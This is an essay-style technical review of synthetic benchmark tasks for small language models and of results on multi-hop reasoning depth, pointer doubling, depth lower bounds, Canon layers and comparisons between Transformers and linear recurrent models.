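These are large amounts of data for models of this size. An academic-scale run on web text uses more tokens, but few of them involve multi-step reasoning.

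### Capo, Mano and Lano: checks on other skills

Part 4.1 has three more tasks that can reveal whether a change that improves reasoning depth makes a model worse at something else. Each model trains on only one task, so the comparison shows whether a design is good at several skills separately, but not how well one model would learn them all at once, as a model trained on web text has to.

Capo measures how many facts a model can store in its weights. The training text consists of short biographies of 50,000 to 2 million invented people, each with six attributes such as birth date, university and employer. Each person appears 100 times, in varying English sentences, so that the model has to learn the facts and not the wording. Allen-Zhu estimates how many bits the model has stored per parameter. A birth date, for example, has 67,200 possible values, so it is worth about 16 bits, and a model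 that has stored only the year gets partial credit. Allen-Zhu limits exposures to 100 because after 1,000 the architectures differ much less, and even Transformers without MLP layers store about as much as the others.

Mano requires a model to reason with stored facts. The model receives an arithmetic expression with up to 10, 13 or 16 operations and must give the remainder after dividing the result by 23, without writing any intermediate steps. Each operator comes before its two operands, so the expression needs no brackets. In "+ × 7 5 − 3 9", 7 × 5 is 35, which is 12 modulo 23, and 3 − 9 is −6, which is 17 modulo 23. Their sum is 29, so the answer is 6. Depo provides all the links in the prompt, but Mano requires the model to learn the addition, subtraction and multiplication tables during training and retrieve each result from its weights. Mano can therefore detect an architecture that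 follows links in a text well but uses stored knowledge badly.

Lano tests whether a model can learn a grammar from examples. A program starts with one symbol and repeatedly replaces symbols with strings according to fixed rules, choosing at random where several rules apply, until only the digits 1, 2 and 3 are left. The resulting sentences are hundreds of digits long, up to 1,000 in the hardest version. The same few digits can come from many different rules, so a model often can't determine which part of the structure it is in without considering the whole sentence. Trained models generate sentences, and a parser checks whether the grammar could have produced them. Allen-Zhu samples each token at random from the model's predicted probabilities, because always choosing the most likely token would produce the same sentence every time and a score of either 0% or 100%.

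## How many layers does a k-step problem need, and how much data does it take to learn?

In Part 4.1, a plain 12-layer Transformer with a width of 768 could answer Depo questions of only about four hops. The limit may be one of expressivity, meaning 12 layers are too few for a longer chain, or one of learnability, meaning the layers are sufficient but training did not find a solution. The difference matters for ranking architectures because more or better training can fix a failure to learn but not a shortage of layers.

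### Pointer doubling

A network can follow a 16-hop chain in far fewer than 16 layers if it combines hops. Following one link per layer, the obvious method, takes at least 16. Take the six-node cycle from the Depo example, 4→1→6→3→2→5→4, and suppose that one layer has found where each node leads in one hop. The next layer can apply that one-hop map twice to get the two-hop map. Applying the two-hop map twice gives the four-hop map, and so on.

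| Start | 1 hop | 2 hops | 4 hops | 8 hops | 16 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The two-hop column maps node 6 to node 2 and node 2 to node 4, so node 6 leads to node 4 in four hops. Computer scientists call this method pointer doubling. (The 8-hop column repeats the 2-hop column only because this cycle has six nodes.) Four rounds of doubling turn the one-hop map into the 16-hop map, and k hops take log₂ k rounds when k is a power of two. Other hop counts require combining maps, such as 8 + 2 + 1 for 11 hops.

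Doubling takes more work than following a single chain because it needs the destination of every node, not just the nodes on the chain. Attention suits doubling well because all positions in a layer can do their own lookups in parallel.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, turned this idea into a theorem. Their task, k-hop induction heads, repeats the lookup that an induction head performs. Take this string:

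b a e b c a b e b d e a

The last letter is a. The letter b follows the previous a, so b is the one-hop answer. The letter c follows the b before that one, so c is the two-hop answer.

Sanford and colleagues proved that a causal Transformer with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers (rounding the logarithm down) and one attention head per layer can solve this task for any k. Its width does not have to grow with the length of the text. The first two layers form an induction head, which finds the one-hop destination, and each further layer doubles the number of hops, so six layers are enough for sixteen hops.

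The theorem makes generous assumptions. The network may apply any function to the vector at a single position, and the function may differ between positions. The number of bits in each stored number grows with the logarithm of the text's length. The proof covers only which functions the network can represent, not whether it can learn them.

In the same paper, Sanford and colleagues tested learnability by training Transformers with two to six layers on random strings of 100 tokens, using a four-letter alphabet and hop counts from 0 to 16. With three layers, the model answered questions of up to 2 hops with an error of at most 1%. Four layers were enough for about 4 hops, five for 8 and six for 16, as the formula predicts.

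The trained networks also seemed to use roughly the same method as the proof. In one six-layer model, layers 2 to 6 had attention heads that pointed to positions 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 hops away, compared with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 in the proof. Doubling both the width and the number of heads helped about as much as adding a layer, but the wider model had about three times as many parameters as the deeper one.

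These conditions were easy because the smallest width, 128, was larger than the number of tokens in the text, and with four letters each hop goes back only a short way. Even so, the experiments show that models can learn something close to pointer doubling through ordinary training.

### What the impossibility results rule out

Other theorems set lower limits on depth. People often cite them as evidence that Transformers can't do multi-step reasoning, so we should check what they imply for models and problems of the size used in Part 4.1.

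Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, considered a single attention layer on a problem that requires two lookups. The prompt lists each person's mother and each mother's profession, and the question is what profession John's mother has. At the position of "John", the layer has to compute its query before it has retrieved the mother's name. The information it retrieves from the list of professions therefore can't depend on who she is, and has to cover every possible mother.

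With n possible mothers and n possible professions, the full list takes n log₂ n bits to describe. Each of the H heads returns d numbers and one total weight, all with p bits of precision, so the layer receives at most H(d + 1)p bits about the list. If that is less than n log₂ n, the layer must sometimes answer wrongly. If the lists are random and the layer receives only half the bits it needs, it gets at least one question in six wrong on average.

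This limit doesn't affect problems as small as Depo's. A layer with 12 heads of 64 numbers each, at 16 bits per number, receives up to 12,480 bits. The largest Depo list has 375 nodes and takes about 3,200 bits to describe, and the limit would apply only from about 1,200 nodes. Peng and colleagues also note that their argument doesn't work for more than one layer. *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) proposes a different attention mechanism to overcome limits of this kind.

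Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first limit on multi-layer Transformers that doesn't rest on an unproven conjecture. In their task, the model applies L functions in turn, and each function after the first also takes an extra input. The prompt gives all these extra inputs in its last token, so a causal Transformer can't start combining functions until it gets there. If the functions took no extra inputs, earlier positions could combine them in advance, much as in pointer doubling. A small Transformer with L + 1 layers can solve the task, but one with L layers needs a size that grows as a power of the prompt's length. An encoder, in which every position can attend to the whole prompt, needs only on the order of log L layers.

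Causal attention can therefore make the required depth grow in step with the number of lookups. But the theorem covers only extremely long prompts, because it requires Hdp to be at most n raised to the power 1/16ᴸ, where n is the prompt's length. Hdp is 12,288 for the layer described above, so the prompt would need about 10⁶⁵ tokens even with L = 1, and each further layer makes that number vastly larger.

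The lower bound for k-hop induction heads has a similar restriction. Sanford and colleagues showed that depth must grow in proportion to log k if a well-known conjecture about parallel computing is true. The conjecture is that computers that each hold a small part of the input and exchange messages in rounds need a number of rounds proportional to log N to tell one cycle of N nodes from two cycles of N/2 nodes. These computers can simulate a Transformer with a fixed number of rounds per layer, so a shallower Transformer that solved the task would contradict the conjecture. The bound requires the width times the number of heads to grow more slowly than k, so it doesn't apply to a model of width 768 making 16 hops.

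Recurrent models provably need either k layers or a width that grows at least as fast as N/k⁶, where N is the length of the text. This result covers Mamba and other models that pass a fixed-size state from token to token. The chain in this task runs backwards from the end of the text, while a recurrent layer reads forwards without information about which links it will need. This gives attention an advantage on very long texts. But for 2,048 tokens and eight hops, N/k⁶ is below 0.01, so the theorem can't explain a linear model's low score on Depo.

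*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) examines instead how much a Transformer gains from extra layers. If its depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length, a Transformer can determine whether two nodes in a graph are connected and can recognise any regular language, a problem closely related to state tracking. Assuming standard conjectures in complexity theory, a Transformer of fixed depth cannot solve the graph problem for inputs of every length, and there are regular languages it cannot recognise at every length. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers are enough for graphs of up to 128 nodes, and 80 layers for graphs of up to 2.1 billion.

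Those two figures imply two extra layers for each doubling of the graph, on top of about 18 layers of overhead. The construction therefore guarantees nothing for a 12-layer model. The overhead comes from the general-purpose operations in the proof, and a trained network might need fewer layers. Depo also doesn't test connectivity, because every node lies on the same cycle.

### Could a 12-layer model answer 16-hop Depo questions?

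Six layers are enough for 16 hops in the k-hop induction heads task, but Depo differs from that task in a way that affects pointer doubling. In the induction task, each hop leads to an earlier position in the text. That position's own next hop can be computed from the text up to that point, so a later position can use the result to compute further hops.

Depo lists its links in shuffled order. In the list 3 2 5 4 1 6 2 5 4 1 6 3, the link from 3 to 2 comes first and the link from 2 to 5 comes fourth. With causal attention, the model can't see the fourth link when it processes the first, so it can't work out at that position where 3 leads in two hops. At the last link, from 6 to 3, it can use the link from 3 to 2 because that one comes earlier. Doubling therefore works directly for only some links, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that six layers are enough. Depo's names can also be several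 tokens long, and assembling them may take extra layers.

A model could still follow the chain one link at a time, starting from the query, because the query comes after the whole list. If one or two layers pair up the ends of each link and every later layer makes one hop, 12 layers are enough for about ten hops, well beyond the four that the plain Transformer reached.

The best evidence on 16-hop problems comes from trained models. Transformers with Canon layers reached high accuracy on 16-hop questions in Depo2, although no Transformer in these comparisons had more than 12 layers. Allen-Zhu argues that Canon layers save at most one attention layer, which is too little to account for so many extra hops.

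Allen-Zhu also found that the plain 12-layer model could answer four-hop questions when it was trained on questions of up to four hops. When the training questions went up to eight hops, its accuracy on four-hop questions was close to zero. The number of layers was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from training.

### How the amount of data grows with k

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) measured how much training data a model needs to learn a k-hop skill. Their model had to learn the facts during training and recall them from its weights, whereas Depo supplies all the links in the prompt.

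The dataset had 500 invented people, divided into five levels of 100. Each person had 20 relations, such as "instructor" or "teacher", and each relation led to a random person one level up. The training text stated all these facts and included some of the possible questions, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" In the test, the model had to answer questions it hadn't seen with a name straight away. A smaller version had 250 people and 10 relations. The model was the size of GPT-2 small, with 12 layers and random starting weights.

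Yao and colleagues trained a separate model for each hop count and increased the number of training questions in increments. The table gives the smallest number they tried that brought accuracy above 80%, and the share of all possible questions it represents.

| Version | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 relations | 4,000 (80%) | 20,000 (40%) | 80,000 (16%) |
| 20 relations | 20,000 (50%) | 200,000 (25%) | 2,000,000 (12.5%) |

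The change from failure to success was abrupt. With 20 relations, training on a million four-hop questions gave 6.3% accuracy, and training on two million gave 100%. Larger models didn't help much. On the smaller version, GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large needed the same numbers of questions as GPT-2 small.

Yao and colleagues describe this growth as exponential in k. They tested only three hop counts, which is few for fitting a curve, but they also tested the likely cause. A four-hop question with 20 relations can combine them in 20⁴, or 160,000, ways. When they allowed only one relation in the first position and one in the second, the model learned four hops from 20,000 questions instead of two million. It still had to make four lookups, so the need for so much data came mainly from the number of combinations.

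This data requirement shouldn't carry over directly to Depo. Depo has only one relation, "leads to", so a longer chain repeats the same lookup without creating new combinations of relations. Because the supply of problems is unlimited, the relevant measure is how many training steps a model needs rather than the number of distinct questions.

Yao and colleagues also tested depth by training models with two to five layers on the smaller version, using enough questions for a 12-layer model to succeed. To get above 90% accuracy, a model needed three layers for two hops, four for three hops and five for four hops. These results look like one extra layer per hop, but they are also within one layer of the formula for pointer doubling, which gives three, three and four. Chains of up to four hops are too short to separate the two patterns by layer counts alone. The shallow models that fell short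 of 90% may also have had too little data rather than too few layers.

Yao and colleagues examined the model's internal vectors and found that it looked up one intermediate person after another. They replaced the last token's vector in one layer with the vector from a question that differed in only one intermediate person, then measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. When the first person differed, the probability fell mainly for replacements in layer 1. When the second differed, it fell mainly for replacements in layers 2 and 3, and for later people the effect appeared in still deeper layers.

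A plausible reason that training produced doubling in k-hop induction heads but step-by-step lookup here is the number of facts the model would have to store. In k-hop induction heads, each position has a single destination to store. Here, a model that combined "teacher of" and "instructor of" in advance would have to store where the combination leads for each of the 100 people who might appear in the question. With 400 pairs of relations, that makes 40,000 extra facts.

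They also proved that depth must grow in proportion to k if where the model attends doesn't depend on the person in the question. The bound is L ≥ k/(8pdH). For a model with width d = 768, H = 12 heads and p = 16 bits per number, it requires more than one layer only when k exceeds about 1.2 million. For networks of this size, the evidence for step-by-step lookup therefore comes from the experiments, not the theorem.

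### Why shorter chains in the training data help

Yao and colleagues then added easier questions. In one version, the model trained on a mix of two-, three- and four-hop questions from the start. In another, it followed a curriculum that began with two-hop questions, then added three-hop questions, then four-hop questions. Both versions used the same easier questions and the same total number of training steps.

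With the curriculum, the model reached perfect accuracy with 100,000 four-hop questions instead of two million. Including the 132,000 easier questions, the total was about a ninth of what the model needed without them. Mixing all the questions from the start helped only modestly, and the model still needed two million four-hop questions.

Shorter chains help partly because they let a model lower its loss before it has learned the full chain. Suppose a model has learned only the first of eight hops. This hardly improves its predictions if every training question needs all eight, because the answer could still be almost any node. But if the questions are spread evenly over one to eight hops, the model now gets the one-hop questions right, which are an eighth of the total. On a Depo cycle with 375 nodes, guessing gives a loss of ln 375, or about 5.9, per answer, so each hop count the model masters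 lowers the average loss by an eighth of that, about 0.74. The model can then build on what it has learned for k hops to learn k + 1.

Allen-Zhu observed that models in Depo learn one hop first, then two, then three, and therefore thinks training data must contain every shorter chain. Allen-Zhu also argues that the lower layers have to keep changing while the model learns longer chains, a process called backward feature correction.

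Transformers can learn Depo with all hop counts mixed from the start, whereas Yao and colleagues found that mixing helped little. The most likely explanation is that their model saw the same questions many times, so it could lower its loss on four-hop questions by memorising the answers instead of learning to chain lookups. A model trained on Depo can't do this because the problems are always fresh. At first it can make progress only on short chains, so nobody has to impose an order on the questions. The experiments don't test this explanation directly. One could test it by training on Depo with a fixed, limited set of problems and checking whether a curriculum then matters.

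On Depo, an architecture that learns two-hop problems slowly will also start learning three- and four-hop problems later. A small difference in learning speed can grow into a large difference in eight-hop accuracy by the end of a fixed training run.

### Starting from something other than random weights

*Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, which supplied the ten-node version of Depo described earlier, found that whether one small Transformer learns four hops at all can depend on whether it starts from random weights.

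The model had four layers and a width of 512. It was first trained to simulate a stack, a memory in which the last item added is the first removed. Each example listed operations, such as "push A, push B, pop, push C", and the model had to output what remained, here A and C. It was then trained on ordinary text, either FineWeb-Edu or a collection of simple children's stories, and finally on Depo questions of one to four hops. A comparison model did not have the stack phase.

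The model that had practised on the stack learned faster at all four hop counts and ended with nearly perfect accuracy on each. The comparison model still couldn't answer four-hop questions reliably after 100,000 training steps on Depo. Both models had the same number of layers and the same width, so the architecture could represent a solution at this size, but the comparison model had failed to learn one.

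Before the Depo phase, the model with stack practice had a similar or slightly higher language loss than the comparison model on both text collections, so anyone choosing between them by that loss would have picked the wrong model.

The paper includes several checks on why the practice helped:

- **Extra training.** Models that did the same stack practice after the language phase ended up worse at four hops than models with no stack practice. The additional training steps alone therefore can't explain the gain.
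- **Size of the weights.** Shuffling the trained weights within each matrix keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement. When models went straight from the stack to Depo, shuffled weights were somewhat better than random ones but much worse than intact ones, especially on longer chains.
- **Type of practice.** A queue, in which the first item added is the first to come out, gave poor results on Depo, although its examples looked almost the same.

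Stack practice also helped somewhat outside puzzles. In a 135-million-parameter language model, it raised the score after fine-tuning from 38.1 to 42.0 on MuSiQue, a set of multi-hop questions in English. The improvement was consistent for questions in which each step depends on the last, but not for those that compare or combine separate facts.

These results suggest that the rankings in Part 4.1 could change with earlier training. The models there learn each skill from scratch, but a language model has already learned many other things when it encounters most multi-hop problems. If one design gains more than another from that earlier training, the order could change even where the gap is large, since a short period of practice was enough to raise four-hop accuracy from failure to near-perfect. Designs whose main advantage is faster learning, such as Transformers with Canon layers, might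 lose some of their lead if practice on another task helped plain Transformers as much.

The experiment used only Transformers, so it doesn't show whether any ranking would change. To find out, researchers could give the same stack practice to Transformers, GLA, Mamba2 and GDN, with and without Canon layers, then train them all on the full-size Depo task.

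## What do the tasks reveal about changes inside a Transformer?

The largest improvement that Allen-Zhu found on Depo comes from an addition that makes up less than half a percent of a small Transformer's weights. Allen-Zhu named it the Canon layer, after the musical form in which several voices play the same melody at fixed delays. It adds a weighted mix of the current token's vector and the three before it:

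h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀⊙hₜ + w₁⊙hₜ₋₁ + w₂⊙hₜ₋₂ + w₃⊙hₜ₋₃.

Here hₜ is the vector at position *t*, and ⊙ multiplies two lists coordinate by coordinate. Each w is a list of learned weights, one per coordinate. The same four lists apply at every position, so the weighted sum is a short convolution. The first hₜ is a residual link, which adds the original vector to the convolution's output.

If a list of Depo links ends in 4 1 6 3, the Canon layer adds weighted copies of the vectors for 6, 1 and 4 to the vector at the final 3. That vector then records that 6 came just before 3, and a later query for 6 has to match this record.

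The weights have to differ between coordinates. Allen-Zhu notes that using a single weight for each distance, as in hₜ + 0.4hₜ₋₁ + 0.2hₜ₋₂ + 0.1hₜ₋₃, can make a model worse. A 6 one place back and a 6 two places back then add the same vector at different strengths. If each coordinate has its own weight at each distance, the two 6s add different vectors, which later layers can distinguish.

### Four insertion points and their cost

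Canon layers can go in four places in each Transformer block. The last column gives the number of coordinates they mix in each place, where *d* is the model's width.

| Insertion point | Place in the block | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| A | before attention | d |
| B | on the queries, keys and values | 3d |
| C | before the MLP | d |
| D | inside the MLP, before its nonlinear function | 16d/3 |

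With four weights per coordinate, the full set adds about 41*d* weights to a block that already has about 12*d*², so its share of the weights falls as models get wider. The share is about 0.45% at width 768. In Part 4.2, Allen-Zhu reports 0.15% for a 1.3-billion-parameter model and 0.07% for an 8-billion-parameter one.

Part 4.1 gives a much lower figure, 0.0063%, for a 1.3-billion-parameter model. This matches the number of weights added to one block, about 86,000, divided by the number in the whole model. The model has 24 blocks, so the figure is probably too low by a factor of 24.

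Canon layers add proportionally more computing time than weights. In Part 4.1, a simple implementation of all four Canon layers slowed a 1.3-billion-parameter Transformer by 12.4% in the forward pass, 14.1% in the backward pass and 20.8% when generating text. For Part 4.2, Allen-Zhu merged each Canon layer with a neighbouring operation, which reduced the added time to between 2.1% and 3.3% of a training step on a 4-billion-parameter model. The synthetic comparisons fix the number of training steps, so models with Canon layers got somewhat more computing time. Training the plain models about an eighth longer would probably not close the gaps on Depo.

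### Earlier short convolutions

Short convolutions were in use before Canon layers were introduced. H3, a recurrent model from 2022, included one, and Mamba and the public code for GLA later did the same. Primer, a modified Transformer, applied one to the queries, keys and values. These convolutions all sit roughly at point B and lack the residual connection.

Part 1 of the same series contains another precursor. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on generated grammars like those in Lano and replaced attention's learned weights with plain averages over the last 1, 2, 4, 8 or more tokens. The resulting model beat a GPT-2 model with absolute position encoding and came close to one with RoPE.

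*On the Power of Convolution Augmented Transformer* (2024) also offers independent theory on why such mixing helps with recall. It proves that a single attention layer can solve associative recall and copying if convolutions act on its queries, keys and values. The proof also covers inputs longer than those in training. In the paper's recall experiments, this one-layer model was the only design that succeeded on longer inputs, although its competitors had two layers.

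Part 4.1 adds the residual link and the insertion points outside attention, and tests the layers on tasks that need many lookups in a row.

### How much deeper the chains get

On Depo1 with training questions of up to eight hops, the plain RoPE Transformer scores near zero even on four-hop questions. The same model with Canon layers at all four points scores above 50% on eight-hop questions. On Depo2 with training questions of up to 16 hops, the plain model fails completely, while the model with Canon layers reaches high accuracy on 16-hop questions.

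A single Canon layer can't cover a whole link in Depo2, because a link takes 10 to 14 tokens and the layer reaches back only three. Stacked layers reach further, and if each of the four Canon layers in a block adds three tokens, one block can carry information up to 12 tokens forward without using attention to select a distant position.

Allen-Zhu describes the improvement as a two- to fourfold gain in reasoning depth. This figure seems to come from comparing 8 and 16 hops with the four hops that a plain model manages when its training questions stop at four. The contrast is larger between models trained on the same data, because the plain model then answers almost none of the deeper questions correctly. Depo2 has no questions beyond 16 hops, so it can't show whether the better model would go further.

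The other tasks show smaller gains. On Brevo, the RoPE Transformer with Canon layers does about as well with 90 nodes as the plain one does with 70. On Mano, it does about as well with 13 operations as the plain one does with 10. Allen-Zhu reports both as 30% improvements, but each is one step up in the difficulty settings, so the true figures could be somewhat higher or lower. On Capo, knowledge capacity rises by 10–15%. On Lano, Canon layers help, but the model still struggles with the hardest grammar.

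### Position encoding

The NoPE Transformer scores close to zero on Depo and poorly on the other tasks. With Canon layers, it matches the RoPE Transformer with Canon layers on most tasks and slightly beats it on Depo. It is clearly weaker only on Lano, where distances across long sentences matter more.

The structure of Depo suggests why. To tell the start of a link from its end, a model needs to know which token comes directly before another, and attention without position encoding has very little information about that. A Canon layer provides this information directly because it has separate weights for each of the three preceding tokens. *Convolution for Large Language Models* (Tian, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in a Transformer with short convolutions, where the internal vectors for repeated tokens depended more on their immediate context.

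Allen-Zhu compared Canon layers with ALiBi and Hard-ALiBi, two earlier methods that make attention favour nearby tokens. Both methods improved the NoPE model, but Canon layers improved it far more. In head *h* of *H*, ALiBi subtracts 2^(−8h/H) from the attention score for each token of distance. In a model with 12 heads, the score of a token ten places away falls by 6.3 in the first head, which cuts its weight more than 500-fold relative to the current token, but by only 0.04 in the last. Hard-ALiBi lets head *h* attend only to the nearest *h* tokens, and Allen-Zhu applied that limit to only half of the heads.

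The best overall results came from combining Canon layers with RoPE on a quarter of the dimensions, which beat both full RoPE and no RoPE. Allen-Zhu tried three ways to choose that quarter, such as rotating a quarter of each head's dimensions or all the dimensions in a quarter of the heads, and they performed similarly. Allen-Zhu presents using less RoPE as an advantage for long texts, but the five tasks show only that a model with Canon layers can work well with less RoPE at ordinary lengths. The evidence on longer texts comes from the academic-scale runs.

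Two outside experiments on ordinary text also found that short convolutions can largely make up for missing position encoding. *On the Power of Convolution Augmented Transformer* added convolutions that cover 21 tokens to Pythia, a family of language models, and could then pretrain without position encoding. *Canon Layer Experiments*, from the documentation of the software project Forgather, trained models of 4 million parameters on simple children's stories. Removing RoPE raised the loss by 5.0% in a plain Transformer, from 1.301 to 1.367, but by only 1.0% in one with all four Canon layers. The exact percentages mean little because the models are very small and Forgather reports no repeated runs, but the direction of the difference agrees with the task results.

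### Which parts of a Canon layer matter

Allen-Zhu tested many partial versions, mainly in 12-layer models of width 768. A Canon layer at a single insertion point helped, and adding more points helped further, especially in NoPE models. Canon layers also helped outside attention. Using only points A and C, which leaves attention and the MLP unchanged, gave better results than a Primer-style convolution at point B with no residual link.

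Without the residual link, training was slower and less stable. A nonlinear function after the convolution, which Mamba includes, made no measurable difference.

In the most surprising version, Allen-Zhu set the mixing weights to random values and never trained them, yet the model still did clearly better than a plain Transformer. Most of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on finding a particular set of weights. The rest of the network can learn to use almost any fixed mixture of neighbouring tokens, as long as the mixture weights each distance differently.

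Allen-Zhu developed Canon layers with the help of these same tasks, so good scores on them could partly reflect a design fitted to the tasks. The result with random weights partly addresses this objection, since random weights can't have been fitted to anything. But the number of layers and their placement could have been, and outside evidence on those choices is mixed.

Tian and colleagues, at Peking University, Huawei and Tsinghua University, tried convolutions at 17 places in a block of Qwen3, a widely used open Transformer. Like Canon layers, their best design had a residual link and no nonlinear function, but it covered three tokens instead of four. They got the best results by applying convolutions to the queries, keys and values (point B). In Forgather's experiments, point B alone gave a loss of 1.215, better than the 1.226 from all four points. Adding point A to point B raised the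 loss to 1.260.

Neither result directly contradicts Allen-Zhu's. Children's stories require few chains of lookups, so the extra layers that help on Depo may not lower the loss on them. The outside evidence supports adding a short convolution and suggests that point B is a good place for it. The evidence that the gains add up across all four points comes mainly from Allen-Zhu's own experiments.

### Changes to the MLP

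Allen-Zhu used the same tasks to compare versions of the MLP. A standard MLP multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix. A gated MLP, now the usual choice, computes two sets of numbers from the input and multiplies them together before the last step. The gated version did slightly better on Mano, and its advantage on Brevo was smaller still. But earlier work had found that it stores about 30% less knowledge than a standard MLP when each fact appears only 100 times in training. Adding Canon layers recovered about half of that loss.

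The effect was larger for mixture-of-experts models, which replace each MLP with many MLPs, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. With 32 experts and one active per token, a model could acquire only a tenth as much knowledge as an ordinary Transformer in the same 100 exposures. Adding Canon layers at points A, B and C recovered at least half of the shortfall. Allen-Zhu left out point D because neighbouring tokens may go to different experts, which makes it hard to mix their vectors inside the MLP.

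Both shortfalls come from slow learning rather than limited capacity in the weights, since the differences between architectures shrink when each fact appears more often in training. Canon layers seem to help by speeding up learning.

The Primer study, an earlier one on real text, reported that squaring the output of a ReLU, a simple nonlinear function, helped more than its short convolution did. On Allen-Zhu's tasks, by contrast, the squared function slightly improved standard MLPs and made gated ones worse, and both effects were tiny compared with those of Canon layers. The results may differ because Allen-Zhu chose tasks that need many dependent steps, where information about which tokens are neighbours helps a model most. The ranking of the two changes on these tasks may therefore not hold for text that is mostly easier.

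### Why one saved layer is not enough

Allen-Zhu argues that the two- to fourfold gain in reasoning depth on Depo is too large to fit the simplest explanation. Under that explanation, Canon layers do the copying step of recall, which leaves a 12-layer Transformer with only one more attention layer for following links.

That argument holds if a model follows one link per layer, since an extra layer would then add only one hop. It is weaker if the model uses pointer doubling, because an extra layer could increase the number of hops from four to eight.

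The plain model has enough layers for four-hop questions, since the same 12 layers succeed or fail at them depending on the training questions. The limit must therefore lie mostly in training, and any explanation of why Canon layers help has to involve how they change what the model learns in a fixed number of training steps.

### Backward feature correction

Allen-Zhu's explanation builds on earlier theoretical work with Li on how deep networks learn hard functions in stages. Suppose we take a model that has learned to answer questions of up to three hops, freeze its weights, add new layers on top and train only those layers on four-hop questions. The combined network could still represent a solution, but Allen-Zhu reports that this training fails completely in practice.

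The frozen layers fail, possibly because they have discarded information that the fourth hop needs. To answer a three-hop question, the last layer only has to produce the right node. It doesn't have to retain which node the question started from or whether a token belongs to a question or an answer. When the model begins to learn four hops, the lower layers have to start keeping these details, which they can do only if training continues to adjust them. Allen-Zhu and Li call this process backward feature correction.

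Training adjusts weights using gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. Gradients move back through the network from the output, and the residual links between layers help them reach the lower layers. But in a language model, some of the missing details must be stored at earlier tokens, so the gradient also has to move back along the text. Allen-Zhu describes the combined route as diagonal.

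Attention carries gradients to earlier tokens in proportion to its weights. Before a model has learned where to attend, those weights are spread over the whole text. At position 1,000, each earlier token gets a weight of roughly 0.001. A Canon layer passes the gradient at position *t* directly to position *t* − 1, multiplied by w₁. The values in w₁ start as random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, so their typical size is about 0.25. At the start of training, the direct route to the previous token is therefore a few hundred times stronger than the route through attention.

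But Canon layers provide this route only over short distances. Depo lists its links in random order, so the next link in a chain can be more than a thousand tokens away. A Canon layer can help carry a correction from the end of a link to its start, while attention still has to carry it from one link to another. The explanation is therefore most plausible if the difficult part of learning lies within the links.

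### Testing the explanation

Allen-Zhu offers two main observations in support. One is that models with Canon layers only in the first block got just a small part of the gain from Canon layers, and the shortfall was largest on the 16-hop version of Depo2 and in NoPE models. If Canon layers helped mainly by assembling names and pairing up the ends of links, the first block should have provided most of the gain.

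The learning curves also support this explanation. In some runs, the curves for one-hop questions are nearly identical with and without Canon layers, while those for 2 to 16 hops are much better with them. In those runs, Canon layers helped the model progress from one hop to the next rather than making the basic lookup easier to learn.

The random, untrained weights also fit this explanation, since a gradient can pass through fixed weights as easily as through learned ones. The stack practice in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* also sped up the learning of deeper chains without changing the architecture. This supports treating Depo scores as a measure of learning speed, but it doesn't show that stack practice and Canon layers work the same way.

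Canon layers in later blocks change the forward computation as well as the gradients, which could also explain all these observations. They could help at every hop by keeping the tokens of a name together or by marking which end of a link a token belongs to. Allen-Zhu suggests something similar for NoPE models, that without position encoding they have to locate neighbouring tokens again in every layer. If Canon layers help in this way, having them only in the first block would not be enough. One-hop questions could be unaffected because a model with 8 or 12 layers already answers them easily.

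To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to measure backward feature correction directly. They could leave the Canon formula's forward computation unchanged but block the gradient through its three neighbour terms. If the diagonal route matters, most of the gain on deep questions should disappear. If the gain remains, Canon layers help mainly through the forward computation. They could also save copies of a model throughout training and check whether its lower layers start to store the details needed for four-hop questions just as the model begins to learn those questions.

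Part 4.1 includes neither test. Allen-Zhu did some preliminary probing of models trained on Depo and found that the models record whether a token comes first or second in its link and process the list before the first question appears. The paper omits the detailed results, and these findings concern what the models compute, not how they learned it. The tasks therefore provide good evidence that Canon layers speed up the learning of deep chains, but the explanation for the speedup is still a hypothesis.

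Allen-Zhu claims only faster learning, not a new capability. The expectation is that a plain RoPE Transformer could reach similar accuracy on the 16-hop version of Depo2 with unlimited data and training steps, but the paper has no run long enough to check this. The plain model didn't learn the task in 100,000 to 150,000 steps, so the results don't show whether it would need twice as many or a hundred times as many.

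## What do the tasks reveal about Transformers and linear recurrent models?

Allen-Zhu first compared the architectures in their standard forms. The Transformer with RoPE did best on reasoning depth (Depo) and grammar (Lano). Mamba2 was strong on the two knowledge tasks, Capo and Mano, and GDN beat the Transformer on reasoning breadth (Brevo). GLA was the weakest overall.

The standard versions of Mamba2 and GDN contain a short convolution, while the GLA and Transformer models in this comparison had none. The lead of Mamba2 and GDN over GLA may therefore come at least partly from the convolution, rather than from their more elaborate rules for updating memory.

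### The built-in short convolution

When Allen-Zhu removed the built-in convolutions from Mamba2 and the original Mamba, their scores fell to about the level of GLA. GDN depended less on its convolution. Without it, GDN failed on Mano and Lano but did about as well as before on Depo and Brevo.

Adding local mixing improved GLA's reasoning. With a convolution at point B and Canon layers at the other three points, GLA went from answering one-hop questions on Depo to answering four-hop ones. Its reasoning breadth doubled, and it overtook Mamba2 on Brevo. Canon layers placed only outside the recurrent layer often worked as well as the built-in convolution, so the exact position of the mixing matters little.

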